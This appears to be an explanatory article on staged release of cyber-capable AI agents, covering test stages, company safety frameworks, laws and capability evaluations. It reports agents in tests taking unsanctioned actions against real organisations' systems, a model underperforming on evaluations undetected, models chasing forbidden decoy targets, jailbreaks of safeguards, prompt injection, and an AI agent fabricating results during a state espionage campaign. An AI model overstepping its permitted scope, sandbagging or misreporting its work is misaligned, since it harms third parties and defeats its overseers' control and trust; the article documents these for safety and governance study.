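# Staged release of cyber-capable AI agents, from isolated tests to general availability

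## What cyber-capable agents are and the four stages of releasing them

A cyber-capable agent is an AI model, equipped with tools such as a command line and a web browser, that can carry out many steps of a cyberattack or a security test by itself. Staged release means widening access to such a model in steps. Its developer and outside testers first run it in isolation and against simulated networks. Vetted defenders then use it on real systems, and the public gets access last. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both used some version of this process to release their strongest models of 2026.

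The case for releasing agents in stages is that defenders and attackers use the same skill. Finding a vulnerability in a bank's software takes the same work whether the bank or a thief is running the agent. Security firms already sell this work as penetration testing, which the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Advent Glossary* (2018) defines as an authorised search for weaknesses so that the owner can fix them. Withholding the agent from everyone would deprive defenders of it, but releasing it to everyone at once would give attackers access the same day.

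### From one flaw to a whole network

Suppose testers build a fictional company with a website, some office computers and a payroll server, and give an agent a single instruction, to read the payroll file. The agent starts with the website's code and finds that a form meant for photographs accepts any file, including programs. It writes a small program and uploads it through the form, which lets it into the web server. There it finds a password that an administrator left in a notes file. The password also opens an office computer, which leads to another with wider privileges, and eventually the agent controls the administrator's own account, which gives it access to every machine in the company. The agent works much as a human intruder would, but no person tells it what to try next.

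The careless form is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. The uploaded program is an exploit, working code or a sequence of actions that takes advantage of the flaw. If the form came with a product that thousands of firms use, and its maintainers had never noticed the problem, the flaw would be a zero-day. *Zero-Day Attack*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the term for attacks on previously unknown vulnerabilities in hardware or software. Zero-days matter because no fix exists yet, so installing every update does not protect against them.

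Agents could not always complete a whole sequence like this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested leading models since 2023, measures the length of the cyber tasks that a model can finish in about half its attempts, based on how long a human expert would need. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, that length grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step takeover of an entire simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models have since taken over the whole of a better-protected network in which the testers had planted no way in.

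Developers use safeguards to limit what users can get from such models. They train the model to refuse some requests, and they run classifiers, which are smaller automated systems, alongside it to flag or block harmful requests, outputs or actions. When the classifiers on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flag a cybersecurity request, for instance, a weaker model answers instead. Developers also check accounts and monitor use. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak allows a whole class of harmful behaviour.

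### The four stages

| Stage | What the agent can reach | Who operates it | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated test | Set tasks in a sandbox, with no route to real systems | The developer's staff or outside evaluators | Usually off |
| Cyber range | A simulated network of made-up targets; in some tests the open internet too | The developer's staff or outside evaluators | Usually off |
| Restricted live access | Real systems that the user has permission to test | Vetted organisations and individuals | Loosened for security work; identity checks and account controls stay on |
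| General release | Whatever the user connects it to | Anyone who accepts the terms | On |

People can undo less at each later stage in the table. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to stop a program from reaching anything outside it. According to NIST's *Sandbox*, such a program usually cannot access the file system or the network. If an agent misbehaves in a sandbox, the tester stops the run and deletes the machine, but this does not erase knowledge gained during the test. While OpenAI was testing its model GPT-6 Astra on recently published flaws in V8, the component of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, the model also found and used two previously unknown flaws (zero-days). The zero-days existed in everyone's copy of V8, and OpenAI reported them to the maintainers, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

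Cyber ranges started out as training grounds for people. NIST's *Cyber Ranges* recommends them as a safe and legal place to gain hands-on skills. AISI builds its own as networks of machines, services and vulnerabilities that form a chain, starting from the moment an intruder first gets in. Testers can wipe a range without harming anyone, since no real company depends on it. But if they leave the internet on, anything the agent does there happens on other people's computers. When agents in AISI's ranges acted against real people and organisations in July 2026, staff ended every run within an hour of the alarm, but needed help from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to remove what the agents had left on it.

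In the restricted live access stage, agents work on systems that people rely on. OpenAI reserves GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5, for authorised offensive work such as penetration testing and exploit development, and requires stronger identity verification than it does for ordinary customers. If a session goes wrong, the developer can close the account and the system's owner can restore from backups, but neither can undo a hospital server's downtime or retrieve an exploit that a vetted user has copied and shared.

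After general release, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can still tighten a classifier overnight or withdraw the model from everyone, as Anthropic did for a time with Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, but neither step undoes harm already done to third parties. A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters. AISI notes that users can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off the monitoring, and that the developer cannot patch the copies.

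### Releases out of order

Mythos Preview followed the sequence fairly closely. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for wide release and in April 2026 gave it to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In June the company decided that its safeguards were good enough to release a model in the same class to the general public. That launch, however, covered two stages in one day. Everybody got Fable 5 with classifiers on, while a small group of defenders got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cyber safeguards lifted. The November versions kept the split, and organisations can apply for the less restricted one through a verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

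OpenAI has gone in the opposite direction. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber two weeks after the general release of GPT-5.5. In February, the company had similarly strengthened safeguards for all users while piloting its scheme for vetted users, as described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Testing also continues after release. AISI published its latest range results for GPT-6 Astra on 1 December, about three months after the model's public release, and ran those tests with the cyber safeguards disabled.

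A stage therefore applies to a combination of model, safeguards, user and targets. The same model can, at the same time, help a student debug homework with every classifier on, probe a power company's servers for its security team, and attack a simulated company in a government laboratory. The model therefore has no single stage, and evidence that supports one of these uses may not support the others.

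### Misuse and unauthorised action

A person can misuse a cyber-capable agent by asking it to break into a system they have no right to enter. The agent can also take unauthorised actions without anyone intending harm. OpenAI treats these as separate pathways to severe harm and notes that unauthorised actions can happen during a model's development as well as after its release.

Safeguards against misuse don't necessarily prevent an agent from taking unauthorised action. Checking a customer's identity guards against misuse but does nothing to keep the agent within the systems the customer has permission to test. A classifier that screens requests does little when the request is legitimate ("solve this exercise") and the agent exceeds its permission forty steps later. To prevent unauthorised action, OpenAI trains the model to stay within its assigned scope. As a backup, monitors check the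 model's reasoning and actions and halt anything that appears out of scope.

The main danger depends on the stage. In an isolated test, it is unauthorised action by the agent, because the operators are trusted staff and misuse would mostly require an insider or a thief who copies the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists encrypting checkpoints, the saved copies of a model in training, among the company's internal precautions for Astra. General release gives many strangers access, so misuse becomes the main danger. Unauthorised action is still a risk, and OpenAI runs its monitors whenever a member of the public uses Astra with tools.

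Prompt injection falls partly into both categories. An outsider hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will later read, and the agent then does something that neither its user nor its developer wanted. Vetting users doesn't prevent this, because the user is innocent and the outsider never opens an account.

### What counts as evidence

A developer that wants to move a model to the next release stage can offer evidence about how capable the model is, how well its safeguards hold, and how it behaves when nobody asks it to do harm. A good result in one of these areas is very weak evidence about the others.

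Capability is the easiest to quantify. Testers often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025; a year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, as AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Such figures can understate or overstate ability. On the ranges, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text in which models read and write), so the results probably understate its ability. But the ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the results also overstate how well the model would do against a well-run company.

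The strength of a safeguard is measured by how long skilled people need to bypass it. When AISI tested two models released six months apart with requests about biological misuse, its experts found a universal jailbreak in ten minutes for the earlier model and in just over seven hours for the later one. For Fable 5, Anthropic reported that outsiders seeking a reward found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief trial. The 1,000-hour result gives only a lower limit on the effort those outsiders would need. Safeguards do not automatically improve as models become more capable. Across the models that AISI compared, general capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). Resistance depended mostly on how much work the developer had put into safeguards.

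Evidence about behaviour is newer and harder to generalize from one setting to another. Testers usually give an agent the opportunity to take a forbidden shortcut and see whether it does. OpenAI gave agents extremely hard exploit-writing tasks with decoy targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of Astra, went for the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. That is encouraging, but it covers only one simulated setting. Anthropic's automated assessment in June had also found a low level of misbehaviour in Mythos 5, about the same as in an earlier model. The next month, under AISI's unusual test conditions, Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions that the institute catalogued. Astra was also able to underperform on evaluations without getting caught when OpenAI pushed it to do so, which makes both behavioural results and capability figures harder to trust.

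### Why testers switch the safeguards off

Testing a model with its safeguards on can measure the safeguards rather than what the model is able to do. In Anthropic's cyber evaluations, classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress. The same model without those safeguards is Mythos 5, which Anthropic described at launch as stronger at cybersecurity than any other model.

By the time of its trends report, which covers models up to October 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The jailbroken models answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as comparable models with no safeguards, so a model's score with safeguards off is a fair estimate of the capability an attacker gets when the safeguards fail. Developers need that score to decide how strong the safeguards have to be. For similar reasons, AISI gave agents access to the open internet, which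 a human attacker would have.

The early stages run the model in its most dangerous form, although they look the safest on paper. The agent has instructions to attack something, no classifier blocks it, and the testers know less about its behaviour than they will later. The only remaining safeguards are the sandbox, the network controls and the people monitoring the test. OpenAI concluded from later tests that its ordinary production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, in which agents running one of its cyber evaluations compromised an outside organisation's systems. AISI acknowledged in its *Incident Report* that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. Its testers must now justify internet access each time they want it.

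## From GPT-2 to written cyber thresholds, 2019 to 2025, and how the thresholds read now

OpenAI first released a model in steps in 2019. The model, GPT-2, could only write text, and it could continue almost any opening sentence with a page of fairly fluent prose. In February the company published a small version with 124 million parameters and withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion, along with the training data and training code. Its announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), explained that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam and phishing messages.

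Larger versions followed in May (355 million parameters) and August (774 million), and the full model came out in November. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Irene Solaiman, Miles Brundage and colleagues explained that the gaps were meant to give people time to study each version before the next release. They wanted to know whether readers believed the text, whether anyone was misusing the smaller versions, and whether software could recognise the model's writing.

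The answers were mixed. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of generated news stories, and the average score out of ten rose from 6.07 for the May version to 6.72 for the August version, then only to 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI's staff watched online forums and found people discussing misuse but no strong evidence that anyone was carrying it out. But a team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company thought too low to rely on by itself, but it still published the model.

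By then withholding it achieved little, because in August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had released their own copy of the full-size model, built with about $50,000 worth of computing. The finding of no misuse was also weaker than it sounds, since only a few partner organisations had access to the version in question. No release could be reversed, because each one put the model's parameters on the open internet.

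### Keeping the model and selling the use of it

OpenAI changed its release method with GPT-3 in 2020, keeping the model on its own computers and letting customers send requests over the internet. Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, gave this approach a name and a rationale in *Structured Access* (2022). Under structured access, a developer gives people controlled use of a system without handing it over. The developer limits what people may use the model for and sets up barriers that stop them from modifying or copying it to escape those limits.

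Restricted live access and general release both depend on structured access, in which the developer keeps the model's parameters. The developer can then give a hospital's security team more access than it gives a stranger, and can revoke that access later. But it also decides who counts as a legitimate defender and what outside researchers can see. Structured access does little once somebody else publishes an equally capable open-weight model, much as the Brown students did in 2019.

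Anthropic planned for different classes of user well before it had a model it considered dangerous in cybersecurity. Its policy log (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 plan for tiered access, in which staff would vet each partner's trustworthiness and the benefit of the intended use before loosening the standard safeguards. The plan mainly concerned chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

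### How cyberattacks entered the company policies

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must have specified protections in place. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The policy mentioned cyberattacks only in a provisional sketch of a later level.

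OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, treated cybersecurity as a main category and graded it from low to critical. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed in May 2024 with two cyber levels. One covered models that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly protected organisations, and the other covered models that could help an amateur carry out severe attacks, for example on national infrastructure. By version 3.0, published in September 2025, a single level had replaced them.

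At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, and Meta and Amazon did so in early 2025. By the end of that year, the nonprofit evaluator METR counted twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, compared the frameworks' cyber sections and found that most focused on two concerns. A model might let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or it might carry out an entire attack without human help. Nearly every company also treated the discovery of zero-days as a major marker.

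The companies set their thresholds differently. A model meets Amazon's if it helps a "moderately skilled actor", someone with roughly an undergraduate's grasp of offensive security, discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Meta describes outcomes rather than abilities, including the automated takeover of a company-sized network that follows best practice and the automated exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them. Meta also includes widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud, which doesn't require hacking.

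### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's text is the most detailed, and later events depended on it. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, has two levels for cybersecurity.

A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Either of two abilities is enough:

- It automates operations from start to finish "against reasonably hardened targets". (A hardened system is one whose owners have closed the usual ways in.)
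- It automates the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

A model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- Equipped with tools, it can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels". It can do so "in many hardened real-world critical systems", and no human intervenes.
- It can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on hardened targets when a person supplies only "a high level desired goal".

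At the High threshold, OpenAI worries that attackers could run many more of the attacks that already exist. At the Critical threshold, it worries that one person could break into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI itself, using methods no defender has seen before.

OpenAI must have security controls in place while it develops a High model, safeguards against misuse before it gives anyone outside the company access, and safeguards against misaligned behaviour (the model acting against its operators' intentions) before it uses the model at large scale internally. For a Critical model, it must halt further development until it has specified what protections would be sufficient. As of April 2025 it had not specified any, but it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

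That update came late, if it came at all. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI still promised to revise the framework, eleven days after determining that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical. When OpenAI confirmed the rating in September, it applied the two conditions from the 2025 text.

### Why Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold

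Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, none of which covers cyberattacks. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and one covers the automation of research. This is version 3.4, which has been in effect since 8 July and which the policy page that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 December lists as current.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy came closer to setting a cyber threshold. From October 2024 the policy listed "cyber operations" among the capabilities Anthropic was still investigating, and described the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. Anthropic had not decided what level of capability would trigger protections, or what those protections would be. The Frontier Model Forum printed this wording in February 2026 next to other companies' thresholds, which makes it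 look firmer than it was. Eleven days later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0.

Anthropic now covers cyber offence in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy Californian law and which sorts models into tiers for this risk. The scaling policy remains voluntary and covers the risks the company considers most serious. The most likely explanation for the split is that the scaling policy uses "catastrophic" to mean something on the order of an existential threat or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and most imaginable cyberattacks fall short of that.

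Anthropic's leaders used their own judgement when they held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its cyber abilities. No threshold in the company's scaling policy required them to. Anthropic had amended the policy that same month to state more clearly that it remained free to pause in circumstances the policy did not cover.

The comparison below uses the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 wording for Google DeepMind and Meta.

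| Company and level | Cyber threshold | Protections during development | Protections before release | Who decides | Intermediate stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Security controls; safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use | Safeguards against misuse | Leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees | Internal use; "trust-based access" as one possible safeguard |
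| OpenAI, Critical | Develops zero-day exploits of all severities in many hardened critical systems, or devises and executes novel attacks from a general goal | Halt until OpenAI has specified sufficient protections | Same, plus everything required at High | As for High | As for High |
| Anthropic | None in the scaling policy; tiers in the compliance framework | None specific to cyber in the scaling policy | None specific to cyber in the scaling policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and a trust in some cases | Internal deployment, for other risks |
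| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Recommended security against theft of the model | A safety case that an internal body accepts | Internal governance body | Large internal deployments, for AI-research levels only |
| Meta | Any of three outcomes: network takeover, mass use of critical zero-days, large-scale fraud | Stop if the model would uniquely enable an outcome and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | No release until the risk falls to moderate | Company leadership | Access for small expert teams while risk stays high |

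### Hardened, many, significant

Almost every threshold depends on an adjective that the company applying it also interprets. OpenAI's High level involves "reasonably hardened" targets and its Critical level "hardened" ones, but the framework has no test for telling them apart. Meta does give examples of the protections it has in mind, such as full patching and a second proof of identity at login. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that its members have only limited agreement on what counts as security best practice, and none yet on how much help to an attacker is "significant".

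The word "many" is no clearer. On a strict reading, a company could wait until a model had broken a long list of critical systems. OpenAI read the word more cautiously in September 2026, when the expert-led part of its evidence came from one browser and one operating system. That reading was sensible, but the wording also allowed a less cautious one.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the 2025 revision, also objects to the word "automating" in the definition of the High level, because a model could make human attackers far more effective before it automates anything. The post considers the Critical level extremely high, but it also treats cyber misuse as a relatively low-stakes risk, as long as the developer can withdraw the model once small-scale abuse is discovered. That argument assumes that small-scale abuse will come first and that someone will notice it.

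The bar for harm is also high. OpenAI built its framework around "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. NotPetya, the 2017 attack that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, would not have qualified, though it is among the costliest cyberattacks on record. The White House estimated its damage at about $10 billion.

Thresholds can be numerical. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, sets one at the point where a model succeeds half the time on offensive cyber challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. Anyone with the same tasks could check whether a model meets it. AISI measures task length in much the same way. METR does not recommend its own example, and weaknesses in the tasks would also affect the score.

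Developers have reasons for keeping the wording loose. Anthropic dropped fixed tests in 2024 because tests chosen in advance can miss new dangers or set off alarms too early, and because its best tests were changing faster than its board could approve them. OpenAI uses automated tests with preset scores as a first indication, then leaves the finding to its Safety Advisory Group, which weighs all the evidence. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for regulators, it adds that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that the model was. These are good reasons for using judgement, but they don't justify leaving "hardened" undefined, since a company could publish a list of reference systems and still let experts decide the doubtful cases.

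### Protections that start at release

The thresholds were written mainly to govern release, but testing a cyber-capable agent is itself risky. OpenAI's framework is the clearest example, because it calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available tools. At the High threshold, the framework requires misuse safeguards for external deployment and misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. A test run by a few staff is neither kind of deployment, so only the security controls apply, and the framework sets no separate rules for the sandbox where the test takes place.

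OpenAI's April 2025 description of the High level lists the risk that a model able to act alone for long periods could bypass sandboxing or monitoring, and so compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. The safeguards listed for that level do not include a containment standard for tests.

Anthropic's policy has a similar gap. For some models that only staff use, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. This duty applies to risks from misalignment and automated research, so skill at breaking into networks alone would not trigger it. The 30-day deadline also falls long after the first tests.

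Protecting the development phase takes time and money. After the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, OpenAI began requiring stronger isolation for work that runs model-written code, and monitoring for every training run and evaluation in which its stronger models use tools. It estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. Some work stayed paused for weeks. A developer that expected rivals to skip these protections would have an incentive to delay them, which may be part of why the early frameworks focused on release.

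By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's protections in separate parts for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Training now takes place without an internet connection and stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). For research workloads, OpenAI can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. An outsider could in principle audit these figures, which is not true of most of the 2025 text.

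### If rivals do not follow

OpenAI's framework has a clause on what it calls marginal risk, which lets the company lower its requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical model in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

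The reasoning is partly right for cybersecurity. If criminals can download an equally capable model with no safeguards, they have little reason to work around the safeguards on OpenAI's, and strict filters mostly get in the way of defenders. But "more protective than the other developer" is a very weak requirement when the other developer has published an open-weight model. The clause also lets OpenAI judge whether relaxing its own safeguards makes things worse.

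Anthropic has gone further and restructured its policy. Version 2.2, in force until February 2026, allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place, whatever competitors did. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit to following the recommendations itself. It argued that if careful developers paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

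Anthropic still makes some firm promises. If it has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will also delay to match its competitors if all of them have strong protections. When a decision to go ahead rests heavily on the argument that others are already creating the danger, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, must both approve. "Highly capable" refers to the threshold for automated research, so a model that could not replace Anthropic's researchers would trigger neither promise to delay, even if it could break into any bank.

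Google DeepMind attached a milder caveat to its framework in February 2025, saying that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. So three leading developers have each reserved some right to adjust to their competitors, though in different words. They may well be right that one company's restraint achieves little by itself, but these caveats make their thresholds weakest when competition is fiercest. That is an argument for putting the obligations into law, as Anthropic has concluded.

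### What the law requires

The European Union, California and New York have all legislated, and all of them leave the developer to write its own threshold.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta declined. Cyber offence is one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The Code defines it as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, by lowering the barriers for attackers or increasing the damage they can do. Signatories must define risk tiers, including at least one that their models have not reached, and must report to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure that involves their model,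 and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

The Code comes closer than the other two laws to recognising stages. It lists gradually opening access to a model as a possible protection, and it requires signatories to run lighter evaluations at points they choose during development. METR's hypothetical developer makes a demanding choice, re-testing the model before giving it new tools, before letting new teams use it and before relying on it for significant internal operations, but a less demanding developer could choose fewer points.

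California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. According to Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, they must also publish a report before releasing each powerful new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and provide confidential summaries of the risks from models in internal use. These summaries cover the period before release, which most company thresholds do not. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for the companies with the heaviest duties, since those duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

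California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The dollar threshold is at least a hundred times lower than the one in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and the damage from NotPetya far exceeded it. This difference helps to explain why OpenAI and Anthropic each maintain a second framework for regulators. OpenAI's second framework sorts cyber risk into three tiers, and the top two largely repeat its High and Critical levels. But SB 53 counts a cyberattack when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack in which a person steers the model throughout may fall outside the definition.

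Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. After late amendments, it follows California's law, and it applies from 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban.

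When SB 53 took effect, Anthropic welcomed it for ensuring that developers could not quietly abandon their commitments as competition intensified. Two months later, the company openly dropped its own unconditional commitment and published an explanation. SB 53 would have allowed the same for a legally required framework, which a developer may change if it publishes the new version and its reasons. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed stricter rules that would let a government agency act on developers' test results. The proposal covers four risks, including offensive cyber operations, which have no threshold in the company's own scaling policy.

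### An espionage campaign before any cyber level

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent, which was then on general release. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), attributed the activity with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to target about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. It mapped networks, found vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted stolen data, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six decisions in each campaign. Anthropic closed the accounts and notified the affected organisations.

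Anthropic is the only source for most of this, and several researchers criticised it for releasing no technical traces that other security teams could check against their own records. The attackers relied mainly on ordinary open-source tools. Claude also fabricated results, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret, so people had to verify its output. Claude's large share of the labour does not show that it supplied a large share of the skill, and the group might have broken into the same organisations without it, only more slowly or with more staff.

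Even on a cautious reading, the campaign fits the thresholds poorly. It might have met OpenAI's High level if "automating" an operation allows for a person approving a few steps, and if the victims were "reasonably hardened", which is unclear from the report. It would probably have missed SB 53's definition, because people supervised the key decisions and nobody has reported damage near $1 billion. The attackers also weren't novices. The Frontier Model Forum noted three months later that company frameworks mostly concern low-skilled attackers and generally have no thresholds for expert, well-funded groups, even though those groups may be able to do the most harm.

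The thresholds arguably worked as intended, since they are meant for disasters, and a few intrusions by a foreign intelligence service are a matter for account monitoring. Monitoring did catch the group in this case, but only after the break-ins. When the model involved was released to the public, no developer had declared that a model had reached a dangerous level in cybersecurity.

OpenAI's models went from 27% on a set of capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In December the company was planning as though each new model could be rated High. It first treated a model as High in February 2026, five months after Anthropic had detected the campaign.

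## Isolated tests and simulated networks, 2023 to December 2026

Scores on capture-the-flag challenges, the simplest cyber tests with numerical results, led OpenAI to plan for a High rating in late 2025. AISI began in 2023 by questioning models in a chat window, then moved to capture-the-flag challenges and later built simulated networks. AISI says it had to make the tests harder because the models kept catching up with them.

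### Capture-the-flag challenges

The tester sets up a target in a sandbox, such as a small website or a program without its source code, and hides a string of letters and numbers, called a flag, behind a weakness. The agent gets tools, a goal and rules about what it may touch. Scoring is easy because the tester only checks whether the agent submitted the right flag.

AISI has 95 of these tasks in four tiers, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They cover reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), web exploitation, cryptography, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. From easiest to hardest, the tiers are technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Recent models get five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt in the two easier tiers and 50 million in the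 two harder ones. A model's score for a tier is its average success rate.

In early 2024 the best models could barely complete the beginners' tasks. By April 2026 Mythos Preview had scored 73% on the expert tasks, but Anthropic's lead didn't last. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, it averaged 71.4% on the expert tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The 4.4-point gap between AISI's two figures for Mythos Preview is larger than the 2.8-point gap between the two models, so their order means little. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were roughly 20 points behind, so the expert tasks could still separate them from the top two models but couldn't reliably rank the top two.

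OpenAI's own challenges had less room left to measure improvement. GPT-5.5 solved 96.3% of them, up from 88.2% for GPT-5.4, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. Axios also reported that GPT-5.5 still struggled to decide which flaws were worth exploiting. Capture-the-flag challenges don't test this skill, because the tester has already chosen the flaw.

### Converting scores into human hours

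Percentage scores on different sets of tasks are hard to compare, so AISI also measures the length of the tasks a model can finish, based on how long they would take an expert. Its estimates of the pace of progress use an 80% success rate, which is stricter than the 50% in its trends report. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could manage 16-minute tasks.

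If that length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, or growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 had fallen to 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then both well above the faster trend. METR's figures for ordinary software engineering imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, so AISI's choice of tasks does not alone explain the fast growth.

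The estimate has weaknesses, most of which AISI acknowledges. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. The curve is also based on a small number of models, although leaving out any one of them shifts the estimate only from 4.7 months to between 4.1 and 5.0.

A more serious problem is that the tasks are too short. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth after AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI keeps that limit partly because, without it, the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

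Thresholds can become outdated quickly. In 2025, METR gave success on half of eight-hour cyber challenges as an example threshold, and a year later Mythos Preview was far past it on AISI's six long tasks. Six tasks are weak evidence, especially since few were timed with real people, but all six results support the same conclusion.

### Answers that are already online

Many public challenges come from past competitions, and competitors often publish their solutions. US government testers at NIST reviewed transcripts of agents working on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks. They found agents looking up published walkthroughs, some of which included the flag itself, so the resulting scores measured how well the agents could search for answers.

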